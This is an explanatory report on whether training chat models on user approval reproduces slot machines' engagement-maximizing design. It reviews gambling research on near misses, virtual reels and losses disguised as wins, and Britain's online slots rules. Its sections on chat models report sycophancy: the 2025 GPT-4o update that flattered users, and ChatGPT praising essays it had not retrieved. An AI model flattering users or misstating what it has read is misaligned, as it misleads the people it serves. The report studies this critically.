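# Does tuning chat models on user approval reproduce engagement-maximizing design? A comparison with gambling machines

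## What is being compared, and what would count as reproducing it?

A slot machine takes a bet, shows a random result within a few seconds and pays out if the symbols form a winning combination. Slot machine makers have spent decades adjusting their machines so that people play for longer. A chat model is a language model that answers what people write to it, like the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Makers of chat models adjust them partly toward the answers that people say they like. If people tend to like whatever keeps them talking, training on approval could lead chat models to prolong use as slot machines do, without anyone intending it.

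The usual source for the gambling half of this comparison is anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's *Addiction by Design* (2012), which draws on fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas to describe a trancelike state that players call the "machine zone". According to 404 Media's *How the World Became a Casino*, anyone reporting on technology addiction eventually comes to the book. Philosophers of language now use it too. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) cite Schüll when they liken ChatGPT's invitations to keep talking to the "addictive design of multi-line slot machines".

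### How a slot machine earns money

A spin is one play of the game, and the stake is what a player bets on it. A chip determines the result. Schüll (2005) explains in *Digital Gambling* that a random number generator runs through combinations of numbers at high speed until the player presses the button. The machine then checks the combination from that moment against a table of payout rates, and pays out or keeps the money.

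A random machine can still make a dependable profit, because its designer chooses how many combinations win and how much each one pays. In *How can gaming machines meet their %RTP if they are random?*, Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, describes a simplified machine with three reels of 20 positions each. Of the 8,000 possible combinations, 56 win prizes of £20 to £250. At 50p a game, 8,000 games cost £4,000, and the machine would pay back £3,600 if every combination came up once. Its return to player is 90%, and the remaining 10% is the house edge, the share of all stakes that the operator keeps on average. Replacing one blank on the third reel with another cherry would raise the return to 92%.

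These averages emerge only over many games, typically a million or more on a fully random machine. The Gambling Commission warns in *Return to player* that players on a machine with an 85% return should not expect to get back 85p for every £1 in a single session.

The Conversation's *How slot machines work* calls a 10% edge "fairly typical." UNLV University Libraries' *Nevada Gaming Win 2025* reports a somewhat lower overall figure for the state's larger venues, where slot machines kept 7.13% of the roughly $150 billion that players staked in 2025. Penny machines kept 9.09%, and penny machines on the Las Vegas Strip kept 10.79%.

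What a player should expect to lose follows from four numbers:

*expected loss = stake × spins per hour × hours played × house edge*

A player who bets $1 a spin, 600 times an hour, against a 10% house edge loses an average of $60 an hour. Know Your Odds, an Australian gambling-information site, does the same calculation with the highest bet and edge that Tasmania allows, A$5 and 13%. Assuming a spin every five seconds, the average loss is A$468 an hour.

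The edge applies to every stake, including money the player has just won. *Gamble While You Gamble*, a study of electronic games in Ontario's charitable gaming centers, describes a player who brings $20 to a slot-like bingo game and bets $1 a play against an edge of 8.9%. The $20 lasts about 225 plays on average, so the player stakes about $225, of which about $205 comes from winnings. At full speed this takes seven and a half minutes.

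An operator who wants to earn more can adjust any of the four numbers. Raising the edge carries some commercial risk because casinos also have to keep players happy (Center for Gaming Research, *Nevada Slot Machines*, 2025). But players may be worse at noticing a higher edge than casinos fear. Writing in The Conversation, a researcher who spent decades in the industry described comparing pairs of games that differed only in their hidden odds. The more expensive game earned significantly more, and players did not move to the cheaper one three feet away.

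Faster play also increases a player's hourly losses. Schüll quotes an industry analyst's estimate that replacing the handle with a button raised the pace from 300 games an hour to as many as 600, and adds that experienced gamblers reach 900. In the example above, those speeds would cost the player $30, $60 and $90 an hour.

The remaining term in the formula is duration, which the industry calls "time on device". If stake, speed and edge are fixed, each additional hour of play is worth as much to the operator as the one before, for as long as the player's money lasts. Designers try to extend play through choices ranging from the height of the seat to the timing of small wins.

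### How a chat model comes to produce answers people like

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the text alone exceeded 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A pretrained model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be a good assistant.

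OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later steps in training ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

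Preference-based fine-tuning uses scores that come, directly or indirectly, from people's judgments. In the standard version, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and that choice is an approval signal. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate an answer. The reward model can score far more answers than anyone could read, and training shifts the chat model toward answers that score well. This also passes the raters' weaknesses on to the chat model. Stone and Stojnić point to earlier findings that non-expert raters often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a mistaken user, which is one cause of sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering people when accuracy calls for something else).

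Approval can come from paid raters or from users, and the difference matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 says that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. A paid rater usually follows instructions to compare answers to someone else's question. A user who clicks thumbs-up is judging an answer to their own question, perhaps about their novel or their divorce, and clicks only when they feel like it. User ratings are therefore closer to real use, but probably more open to flattery. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to its model GPT-4o, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic.

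Approval is one signal among several, though. OpenAI's list of what it rewards also includes whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave. Anthropic says it aims its later training at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. For much of mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer or run the code without relying on human opinion.

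Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight user approval carries in current models. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra says that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT, subject to their settings and opt-outs, but doesn't specify whether that includes thumbs ratings. "Trained on user approval" therefore describes only one part of how chat models are trained, perhaps a small one, and the other parts may weaken its effect.

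### Approval, engagement and retention

When people say that a chatbot gives users what they want, they often conflate three things. *Approval* is a judgment of an answer. *Engagement* is how much someone uses the product, in minutes or messages. *Retention* is the share of users who come back after a given time, such as a week.

Approval, engagement and repeat use are different measures. Someone who asks for an oven temperature in Fahrenheit, gets one line, clicks thumbs-up and closes the window has approved but barely engaged. Someone who spends forty minutes trying to get a working spreadsheet formula out of a model that keeps getting it wrong has engaged a lot without approving of anything. Either might be back tomorrow, the first because it was quick and the second because their employer pays for no other tool. OpenAI separates at least some of these measures when it tests a new model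 on a small group of users, looking at thumbs ratings, preferences between two side-by-side answers, and usage patterns.

Casinos have little need for players' approval. Schüll lists what slot machines record about a player: games per minute, minutes or hours of play, number of visits to the casino, and even drinks. These are engagement and retention metrics, and none of them measures approval. The most devoted players don't keep playing for enjoyment in the ordinary sense, either. Most of the gamblers she interviewed had no illusions of winning big, she wrote in the magazine Risk&Regulation (2013), and one machine designer told her that the best customers "are not interested in entertainment" and want to be "totally absorbed".

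Approval and engagement are different targets, so training on approval will push a model toward engagement only if the answers people rate higher also make them stay longer or return more often. That link could be strong, absent or negative. It would be negative if, for example, models that solve a problem in one reply got the best ratings and the shortest sessions. The link could also depend on who gives the approval. A paid rater who compares two isolated answers doesn't see how long a conversation lasts, and so cannot reward a model for prolonging it.

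### Three senses of "reproduce"

Whether approval training reproduces what slot machine designers built depends on what "reproduce" means. It has three senses worth keeping apart:

- **The same incentive.** Whoever shapes the product gains when people use it for longer or return more often, and steers by that gain.
- **The same mechanisms.** Features that prolong gambling, or close counterparts of them, appear in chat models because of training on approval, and they prolong use there too.
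- **The same harm.** Users lose control over how much they use the product, and pay for it in money, time or health, as heavy machine gamblers do.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a company may want to keep people using its model but fail to do so, or a model may hook some users even though its maker would rather they logged off.

The loss formula is enough to establish the incentive for slot machines, but for chat models the evidence has to come from how companies earn money and how they choose between versions of a model. If a company released the version people used for longer instead of the one they rated more highly, or built a reward signal from session length, that would be strong evidence of engagement-maximizing design. Releasing versions despite a fall in usage would be evidence against it. A company that charges a flat monthly fee also pays for the computing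 behind every answer, so an extra hour of conversation costs it money, but a canceled subscription costs it more. It therefore has a clear interest in retention and a much weaker one in time on device.

To show that the mechanisms are the same, researchers need two findings. First, a feature becomes more common when developers add approval signals to a model's training and change nothing else. Second, people randomly assigned to a version with the feature stay longer than people assigned to one without it. The claim fails if the feature was already there after pretraining, if a designer wrote it into the product by hand, or if it doesn't affect how long people stay.

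The published comparisons fall well short of this so far. Stone and Stojnić rely on one conversation from 2025, in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. The model praised work it had not retrieved, then offered, unprompted, to draft the accompanying letter. Stone and Stojnić conclude that ChatGPT "seems to be designed" to keep people talking. That is a fair reading of the text, but one transcript cannot show where the offer came from or whether such offers lengthen conversations. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) argues that mechanisms similar to those behind other addictive technologies are increasingly common in chatbots. Its examples include limitless conversation topics and support for multiple chats, but a product could have both even if its model was never trained on user approval.

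What keeps people playing gambling machines is also disputed. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling*, a critical review, describes a study in which slowing the machines down made no significant difference to how long people played, how many bets they placed or how much they lost. A $1 cap on bets did reduce all three. The study included too few problem gamblers to show whether slower machines would have helped them, but its results are a reason not to assume that a slot machine feature keeps people playing just because designers included it.

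The best evidence on harm would come from studies that follow chat users over time or assign them different amounts or kinds of use. A one-time survey cannot show whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonely or whether lonely people use chatbots more. If heavy users fared no worse than similar people who used chatbots lightly, that would count against the claim. The harm must also resemble what slot machines do to people. Bad medical advice in an agreeable tone has little in common with that, even though it may do more damage than an evening wasted on a chatbot.

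Problem gamblers supply an estimated 30 to 60 percent of slot machine revenue, according to government-commissioned studies that Schüll cites in Risk&Regulation. The American Gaming Association, the industry's lobby group, replies that addiction resides in people, not in machines. A chatbot company could say the same of its heaviest users. Researchers could test that claim by giving similar people different chatbot designs and comparing their outcomes.

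## How do slot machines keep people playing, and how good is the evidence?

For decades, researchers have tested structural features of slot machines (properties of the game rather than of the player) by giving people versions of a game with more or less of a feature. Most of these experiments measure how players feel, how their bodies react or how often they think they have won. Fewer measure whether people keep playing for longer, which is the result a designer who wants more time on device would care about.

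### Rewards that arrive unpredictably

On a variable-ratio schedule, a reward arrives after an unpredictable number of actions. Slot machines are the textbook example, although strictly they use a similar schedule called random-ratio. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) explain in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* that an experimenter using a variable-ratio schedule sets in advance how many actions will earn a reward, whereas on a random-ratio schedule that number depends on chance each time.

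This makes past spins useless as a guide to the next one. If each spin wins with probability *p*, the chance of *n* losing spins in a row is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If a slot machine pays out on one spin in five on average, about 11% of ten-spin stretches contain no win. A player can therefore learn very little from a losing run, and may keep playing long after the rewards have stopped. Pisklak and colleagues trained pigeons to peck for food that arrived on a fifth of pecks, then cut off the food. Over five further sessions, the birds pecked another 573 to 784 times on average, depending on the version of the experiment.

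People are less dependable. The same researchers gave 296 psychology students a simplified slot machine that cost 5 cents a play and paid 40 cents on one play in five. Unlike casino gamblers, the students made an average profit of 3 cents a play, and they could stop whenever they liked and keep their winnings. Even so, 40% quit within the first 300 plays, so unpredictable rewards were evidently not enough to keep them playing.

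How often a game pays out seems to matter. Newall, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product structural characteristic?*, review experiments in which people choose between machines, and in most of them players preferred the one that paid more often. But random payouts alone don't explain long sessions, since a weekly lottery also pays out at random and few people play it for hours at a time. Random payouts explain long sessions better when combined with the speed of a slot machine, which delivers a result every three to six seconds.

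### Near misses and weighted reels

A near miss is a losing result that looks close to a win, such as cherry, cherry, lemon on a machine that pays for three cherries. A basketball player can use a shot that hits the rim to adjust the next one, but a near miss on a slot machine gives the player no information about the next spin. Skinner, the psychologist who did much of the early work on reward schedules, suggested in 1953 that near misses might still encourage people to keep playing, at no cost to the machine's owner.

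Designers can make near misses more common than the visible reels would suggest. The method dates back to a patent that Inge Telnaes obtained in 1984. As Harrigan (2007) explains in *Slot Machines*, the computer picks a number on a "virtual reel", which has more positions than the physical reel. A table then translates that number into a position on the physical reel, which only displays the result.

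In one of his examples, the physical reel has 22 positions, and the top symbol, a Double 7, occupies two of them. A player watching the reel would guess that it comes up 9.1% of the time. But the virtual reel has 64 positions, and only two lead to a Double 7, so the real figure is 3.1%. If all three reels worked this way, the odds of three Double 7s would appear to be 1 in 1,331 but would actually be 1 in 32,768. The patent describes a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has".

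Weighting alone makes jackpots rarer than they look. To produce extra near misses, designers also use clustering, assigning many virtual positions to the blanks on either side of a top symbol. In Harrigan's example, a reel has 72 virtual positions. The top symbol has one, and the blanks directly above and below it have five each. The symbol therefore lands on the payline, the line that counts, once in 72 spins, but just above or below it ten times in 72.

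Supporters of virtual reels argued that they allow bigger jackpots. Three physical reels with 22 positions each have only 10,648 combinations, so a machine with one winning combination must pay its jackpot about once every 10,648 spins. But Harrigan found that several games with much longer odds had top prizes of 1,000 credits or less for a one-credit bet, which a purely mechanical machine could easily have paid. He also points out that clustering is optional, since a designer could use virtual reels and still give each top symbol a single blank on either side.

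### The Nevada ruling

Nevada's regulators unanimously approved virtual reels in 1983, after hearing objections. The lawyer for International Game Technology (IGT), a large manufacturer, told them that showing jackpot symbols near the payline more often than the odds justified would be "false advertising". He added that if the state allowed it, his company would want to do it too, for the competitive advantage.

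The dispute returned in 1988 over machines made by Universal, a Japanese company. By then about 15,000 of Nevada's 100,000 slot machines were Universal's, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Their software first determined at random whether a spin won or lost. For a losing spin, it then selected which losing combination to display, often one with high-paying symbols on the payline.

Universal's lawyer argued that its machines were no less random than anyone else's, and that competitors were already producing near misses above and below the pay line. IGT's lawyer conceded that his company had used "subliminal inducements" there, but said "we haven't toyed with the pay line". The Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says* reports that the Nevada Gaming Commission voted 4 to 1 against Universal and gave it until the end of the year to alter its machines. Casinos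 could keep using the unaltered machines until then.

The commission applied a practical test, which a state engineer described at the hearing. A patient player should be able to work out the odds of a jackpot by counting how often each symbol appears on the payline. Clustering allows this because the symbols on the payline still appear at their true rate, but Universal's machines made it impossible. Nevada's rules now forbid a "variable secondary decision" that affects what the player sees, but they don't forbid virtual reels or clustering. *Slot Machine Structural Characteristics* (Harrigan, 2008) found that the permitted technique also produces extra near misses on the payline, as a side effect.

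### Do near misses work?

Regulators and manufacturers assumed that near misses keep people playing. In one of the most cited experiments supporting this, Kassinove and Schare had people play a simulated four-reel machine on which near misses came up 15%, 30% or 45% of the time. They then removed all wins and near misses and counted how many more times people played. The 30% group continued longest, averaging 10.3 more plays, compared with 5.9 for the 15% group and 6.7 for the 45% group.

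The difference is about four spins, or less than half a minute in a casino. Pisklak and colleagues point out that results varied so much within each group that a few very persistent players could have produced the gap. When other researchers tried to repeat the finding in three experiments, only one showed any effect of near misses on persistence, and there the most effective rate was 66%. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* still presents the original figure of 30% as the rate that drives people to play more.

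In another well-known study, Côté and colleagues found that people played significantly longer after the wins stopped if near misses continued. But in the first part of that experiment, every win came directly after a near miss. Players saw 12 near misses and 9 wins, so a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin. This made it sensible to keep playing after a near miss, which would not be sensible on a real machine.

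The best evidence that near misses affect players concerns their desire to keep playing. In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (2009), Clark, Lawrence and colleagues built a two-reel game in which either the player or the computer picked a symbol on the left reel. The right reel then spun, and the player won 50 pence if it stopped on the same symbol, which happened on one spin in six. On two spins in six, it stopped one position away, which counted as a near miss. The forty volunteers rated near misses as less pleasant than other losses but reported a stronger desire to keep playing after them, though only when they had picked the symbol themselves.

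Clark and colleagues then scanned the brains of 15 other volunteers as they played. Near misses produced more activity than other losses in the ventral striatum and the insula, two regions that also responded to wins. People whose insula responded more strongly to near misses also scored higher on a questionnaire measuring mistaken beliefs about gambling. In later work, near misses did not make people with insula damage want to play more, which supports a role for this region.

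None of this measures how long anyone plays. A person can feel slightly more eager to continue after one spin and still leave when they would have anyway. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 41 studies of near misses and found nine in which near misses made people more motivated to play. Only three found that near misses extended a session, and two of those were the Kassinove and Schare experiment and the Côté experiment. Three others found no effect on how many times people played. Barton and colleagues conclude that near misses encourage longer play, which seems too confident given these results.

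Pisklak and colleagues ran their own tests of whether near misses make players persist. Once their pigeons and students had learned the game, the researchers replaced all wins with either near misses or "far misses", in which the last two symbols matched instead of the first two. If near misses are rewarding, people and birds who see more of them should play for longer. Near misses did not significantly prolong play in either of two experiments with eight pigeons each, or among the 178 students who played long enough to be compared.

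In their third experiment, the researchers taught eight more pigeons that a particular signal always meant food, and confirmed that the birds responded to it. Then they stopped the food and checked whether the signal kept the birds pecking for longer. It didn't, even though it had predicted food far better than any near miss predicts a win. This way of testing persistence may be too insensitive. If so, both the early positive results and the researchers' own negative ones are unreliable.

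Palmer (2023), whose co-authors include Clark, tested the motivational effect more strictly in four online experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance and 148 to 172 participants in each. Near misses again increased the desire to continue. They also led people to start the next spin sooner and to bet more on it. Participants rated near misses as more pleasant than other losses, the opposite of an earlier finding, and the researchers got the same result when they repeated that experiment.

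Near misses probably affect players, mainly by raising play intensity from one spin to the next. Faster spins and larger bets both increase expected losses per hour, so an operator could profit from near misses even if nobody played for longer. It is still unclear whether near misses also lengthen sessions, especially for problem gamblers, whom most of the experiments did not recruit or deliberately excluded.

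### Losses disguised as wins

Older machines had a single payline. Modern video machines let people bet on many zigzag lines across the screen at once, so a spin can pay out less than the player bet, which cannot happen on a one-line machine. Suppose a player bets 5 cents on each of 20 lines, which costs $1, and matching symbols on one line pay 30 cents. The machine highlights the line, plays a jingle and counts up the credits as it would for a win, even though the player has lost 70 cents.

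In *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010) named these results and worked out how common they are. They obtained the design documents for the game Lucky Larry's Lobstermania through a freedom of information request and calculated all 259 million possible outcomes.

| Lines played | True wins | Losses disguised as wins | Ordinary losses |
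|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

When a player bets on 15 lines, disguised losses outnumber real wins and make long stretches without a payout rare. The chance of going ten spins without any payout is 59% on one line and 2% on 15 lines, although the chance of going ten spins without a real win on 15 lines is still 22%. A designer at one gaming company told Schüll that the player has the perception "that you're winning all the time, when you're really not", and another said "Positive reinforcement hides loss".

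Dixon and colleagues tested whether players respond physically to disguised losses as they do to real wins. They recruited students who had not bet on casino slot machines in the previous 12 months and gave them $200 to play Lobstermania. The students bet $3.75 a spin on all 15 lines while electrodes on their fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal because people sweat slightly. Among the 40 students with usable readings, disguised losses produced about as much arousal as real wins, and both produced more than ordinary losses. However, the students' heart rates slowed more after real wins than after disguised losses.

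The experiment was small, the result was barely statistically significant, and the students weren't risking their own money. Later findings on arousal are mixed. Of the three studies in Barton and colleagues' review that measured skin conductance after disguised losses, one found no effect.

The evidence that people misjudge how often they win is stronger. In Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues' *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (2013), 96 gamblers, most of them recruited at the entrance to an Ontario slots venue, played two blocks of 200 spins on a simulator. Each block contained 28 true wins, 28 disguised losses and 144 ordinary losses. The blocks differed only in whether winning sounds accompanied the payouts. When asked afterwards on how many spins they had won more than they bet, the gamblers guessed 33 on average without the sounds and 36 with them.

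Most players also preferred the block with sound (66 of the 91 who answered), and a few of them thought they had won more in it. But the sounds account for only three of the eight imaginary wins. Since both blocks had the same number of disguised losses, this experiment cannot show how many of the other five came from mistaking losses for wins. Two other studies in Barton and colleagues' review address this more directly. They found that the more disguised losses people saw, the more they overestimated their wins.

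If sounds help disguise losses as wins, different sounds should make those losses easier to recognize. Dixon, Collins and colleagues (2015), in *Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins in Multiline Slot Machines*, tested this on 157 participants, some of whom heard a negative sound after disguised losses. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, measured how long players paused before the next spin, since people usually pause longer after a win. With negative sounds, players' pauses after disguised losses became more like their pauses after ordinary losses.

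It is less clear whether players make this mistake outside the laboratory, or whether it keeps them playing. *Electronic Gaming Machine Consumers' Understanding of Past & Future Spending* compared what 153 machine players said about their past 30 days with their actual records. Players who misjudged their winnings most often underestimated them. So gamblers don't simply go home believing that they have won more than they did, though this doesn't contradict the laboratory results, because remembering a month's winnings is a different task from counting winning spins. On whether the mistake keeps people playing, researchers have mostly shown that players choose multi-line games over single-line ones, but those games also differ in other ways, such as how often anything happens.

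### Speed, autoplay and stop buttons

Manufacturers have sped up slot machines by removing delays. A trade magazine complained in 1985 that when a machine took five or six nickels a game, players wasted time inserting them and sometimes dropping them. Schüll cites the complaint to explain the appeal of credits, which let a player load money once and then bet by pressing a button.

Researchers generally regard fast, continuous games as the most harmful kind of gambling, but the effect of speed is hard to separate from that of the other features these games share. In one experiment, problem gamblers found a slow, silent game less enjoyable and less exciting than a fast one with sound. The researchers changed speed and sound together, so it is unclear which mattered. The study described earlier, in which machines were slowed down, found no significant effect.

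A large study of online gambling raises broader doubts about how much design matters. Newall and colleagues describe an analysis by Auer and Griffiths of more than 40,000 customers of one operator across six types of casino game. Eight structural features together explained only 7.7% of the variation in how many bets people placed. This is evidence against the view that design determines everything, but weaker evidence that design has no effect. A feature that every game shares cannot explain why some customers play more than others, even if all of them would play less without it. A feature might also have little effect on most people and a large one on a minority.

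With autoplay, a player sets a number of spins and the software runs them without button presses. This removes the pause between spins, when the player might decide to stop. Britain has banned autoplay in online slots. But removing the button press could also make the game less appealing. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, near misses increased the desire to play only for people who had chosen their own symbol. The experiment did not test button presses, but if they matter in the same way, autoplay would increase the number of spins while making each one less compelling.

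Stop buttons, by contrast, give players more to do. Pressing one halts the reels early, which makes players feel that their timing matters, although the random number generator has already determined the result. In a presentation to New Hampshire's gambling commission, Harrigan (2010) listed the stop button first among features that contribute to mistaken beliefs and addiction. Clark and colleagues provide some indirect support for the claim about beliefs. Their volunteers thought they had a better chance of winning when they picked the symbol themselves, although the odds were one in six either way. Psychologists call this an illusion of control. Craps players also show it when they throw the dice harder in the hope of a high number.

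### The machine zone

The experiments are mostly based on the assumption that people play because they enjoy winning or think they are about to win. Schüll's interviews suggest a different motive, at least for the heaviest players. One of them, Mollie, was a mother and hotel worker who lost entire paychecks at video poker in two-day binges and cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. "The thing people never understand is that I'm not playing to win," she told Schüll, according to MIT News. She wanted to stay in the "machine zone", where nothing else mattered.

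In Schüll's account, the zone depends on rhythm. Each bet resolves within seconds and the next can begin immediately, so the player has no reason to attend to anything else. Players lose awareness of their worries, other people and even their own bodies. Winning matters mainly because it buys more play. On this view, even a payout smaller than the bet helps the player by making the credits last longer, while a large win can be an unwelcome interruption. The Wilson Quarterly's *Game Theory* retells a story Schüll heard from an industry executive, whose company had to tone down its machines' lights and sounds because players didn't like pausing to celebrate.

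Schüll describes a panel at a Las Vegas convention where company representatives discussed gamblers' desire for time on device. One game developer remarked that with the newer products, "they can really get into that zone." This is good evidence that designers knew about the zone and saw commercial value in it, but it doesn't measure how much their designs contribute to it.

Schüll's fieldwork can show what play is like for people who have lost control of it, but not how many players reach that state, or whether they would have found it elsewhere if the machines had been slower. Some laboratory results also do not fit her account easily. Most of the gamblers in Dixon and colleagues' experiment preferred a machine that played celebratory sounds, though few of them were problem gamblers. By contrast, participants in Newall and colleagues' experiment were more likely to carry on after a loss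 than after a win, which is hard to explain if wins keep people playing. That result fits a wish to continue, but also the more familiar wish to win the money back.

The industry's lobby group attributes addiction to the person, but few researchers go that far. Field and Gaskell (2025), in *Reducing gambling harm requires a balanced focus*, argue that psychological models of gambling addiction have paid too little attention to products, and that they should explain how particular people respond to particular designs. The zone may be one such response. Psychologists at the University of Waterloo have studied a similar absorption, which they call "dark flow", together with depression. A game that shuts out other thoughts presumably appeals more to people whose thoughts are distressing.

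### How casinos learn from their players

A slot machine's owner can try different things and see what earns money, without needing a correct theory of psychology. Player tracking makes this easier. Customers insert a loyalty card or log in to an online account in exchange for points and free meals or bonuses, which lets the casino link every bet to a person. The casino can then see which games keep which customers playing, how long they stay after a change and whether they come back.

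Manufacturers and casinos can then keep the versions that do well and drop the rest. Manufacturers often supply the same game with several payout rates, as with the paired machines with different hidden odds described earlier, so the versions are easy to compare. Over many rounds, this selection could produce machines that are very good at prolonging play, even if nobody at the company could explain why.

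A feature can be widespread in an industry without having the effect the industry believes it has. Slot games come in many themes, and an industry insider has said that variety boosts sales of scratchcards. Newall and colleagues tested whether it has a similar effect on slot play. They gave 990 British online slot players a £5 bonus, which they could keep or gamble at 30p a spin. Some could switch between four themes, and the others had only one. The choice of themes did not make people play for longer or want to play again. About a quarter never played, and the researchers had excluded anyone with signs of serious gambling problems, so the result may not hold for the customers who matter most to a casino.

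### Who the money comes from

Problem gamblers provide a large share of slot machine revenue. In its 2010 report on gambling, Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the national government, estimated that about 600,000 Australians played gaming machines at least weekly and that about 15% of them were problem gamblers. This group, well under 1% of the population, accounted for around 40% of all spending on the machines, with underlying estimates ranging from just over 20% to 60%. Harrigan's presentation gives 60% for Ontario, the top of the range that Schüll cites from government-commissioned studies.

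The range is wide partly because researchers often have to ask people what they spend, and people are bad at remembering. Of the 153 players whose answers researchers could check against records, only four were within 10% of the right amount. Most often, players underestimated their spending, and those who did were off by 78% on average. If problem gamblers forget more than others do, surveys will understate their share of spending. The share also depends on how researchers distinguish problem gamblers from people who merely gamble a lot.

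Even a precise figure for problem gamblers' share of spending wouldn't prove that the machines cause problem gambling. Heavy drinkers also buy a disproportionate amount of alcohol, and spending too much is part of what makes someone a problem gambler. But the concentration of spending does give casinos an incentive to favor games that get problem gamblers to spend more. When a casino keeps whichever game earns the most, the people who lose the most have the most influence over which game that is. If 40% of spending comes from problem gamblers, a change that makes them spend 10% more raises revenue by 4%, even if everyone else spends the same amount as before.

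## What did gambling regulators change, and did it work?

Regulators of machine gambling have tried changing the games, capping what people bet or lose, and giving players information and tools to limit themselves. Britain has tried all three on online slots since 2021.

### Britain's rules for online slots

By the end of October 2021, every spin of a licensed online slot game in Britain had to last at least 2.5 seconds. The Gambling Commission also banned autoplay, split-screen play and features that let players speed up a spin, such as stop buttons. Games could no longer use effects that celebrate losses as wins, and had to show the player's time spent playing and net position (total winnings minus total stakes).

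The speed limit was mild. A spin every 2.5 seconds still allows 1,440 an hour, well above the 900 that Schüll gives for experienced casino players. Many online players already spun more slowly than the limit required, so it didn't affect them. The rules also set no maximum stake, so a player could make up for slower spins by betting more on each one.

Before the rules took effect, Gambling Commission staff listed ways players might offset their effects, according to the commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023). Players might raise their stakes, play for longer, open a second game in another browser tab, or move to other products or unlicensed sites. The new display could also backfire if seeing a loss made people try to win it back.

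### What the 2023 assessment found

The assessment had two main sources. A sample of gambling companies supplied records from the six months before the changes and the six months after, covering more than 430 million sessions. The commission also surveyed 325 people in September 2021, 268 in December and 330 in March 2022, all of whom had played online slots in the previous 12 months.

Sessions became shorter on average, and the share lasting more than an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%. However, the Gambling Commission also reports that total sessions rose from 32.6 million a month to 39.2 million, so the number lasting more than an hour increased by about 6%. The smaller share could mean that the rules helped people stop sooner, but an increase in casual players would also lower it, even if every heavy player carried on as before.

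Like session length, the number of spins per session appears to have fallen. Total spins rose from 35.6 billion to 36.5 billion, but the number of sessions rose much faster. If the spin and session counts cover the same companies, the average session fell from about 182 spins to 155. Slower games and shorter sessions would both have this effect, but so would an influx of casual players.

Players didn't make up for the slower pace by placing larger bets. The share of spins above £2 fell from 3.9% to 3.3%, and the number above £100 fell by more than half, from 396,442 to 174,943. Some companies had introduced their own maximum stakes, which probably explains part of the fall in bets above £100. Losses changed very little. The share of accounts losing more than £1,000 a month fell from 1.9% to 1.7%, and the share losing more than £50 fell from 26.7% to 26.6%.

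The share of survey respondents who reported playing on several tabs, browsers or accounts at once fell from 31% before the changes to 17% in December, then rose to 22% in March. The Gambling Commission reported the overall drop as statistically significant. The rules stopped companies from offering split-screen play, but customers could still open two websites. This suggests that removing a convenient option can change behavior even when a workaround is easy.

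Answers about control were less encouraging. The Gambling Commission found no significant change in players' ability to keep to the time they intended to play. In September 2021, a third of respondents reported a recent binge, meaning they had spent more than they intended or ignored their usual limits. This fell to a quarter in December but returned to a third by March. Among people who had played in the past four weeks, however, the share who said they at least sometimes spent more than they could afford to lose fell from 56% to 48%.

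The survey was a weak test of the rules. Its questions covered the past 12 months, so respondents in December 2021 and March 2022 could have been describing sessions from before the changes. Some companies had also adopted similar measures voluntarily, so part of the "before" group was already playing the safer games. Both problems would make the rules look less effective than they were. The voluntary stake limits and companies' growing efforts to contact customers who showed signs of harm could have made the rules look more effective. The Covid pandemic was also still changing how people gambled. The commission couldn't separate these influences because it had no comparable group of players whose games had stayed the same.

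### Why the commission couldn't measure problem gambling

The assessment doesn't show whether the rules achieved their ultimate aim of reducing harm. The Health Survey for England covered gambling in 2018 and 2021, but its rates of problem gambling for those years weren't comparable because the pandemic had forced a change in the survey's methods. A replacement, the Gambling Survey for Great Britain, was not due to start until the end of 2023 and would use different methods again.

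Even if the survey had stayed the same, a change affecting only slots might barely have shown up in it, because the 2018 figure, that 8.5% of players were problem gamblers, covered online slots, casino games and bingo together. The commission's own survey included some problem gamblers, but usually too few to analyze separately.

The 2023 assessment indicates that players did not offset the rule changes by betting more, and that they probably played a little less intensively. It is unknown whether fewer of them came to harm.

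### Other casino games and a cap on stakes

The commission extended the approach to other online casino games, such as roulette and blackjack, on 17 January 2025. *Remote game design changes*, a guide by the law firm Wiggin, describes six changes to the technical standards, including a minimum of five seconds per game, twice the minimum for slots.

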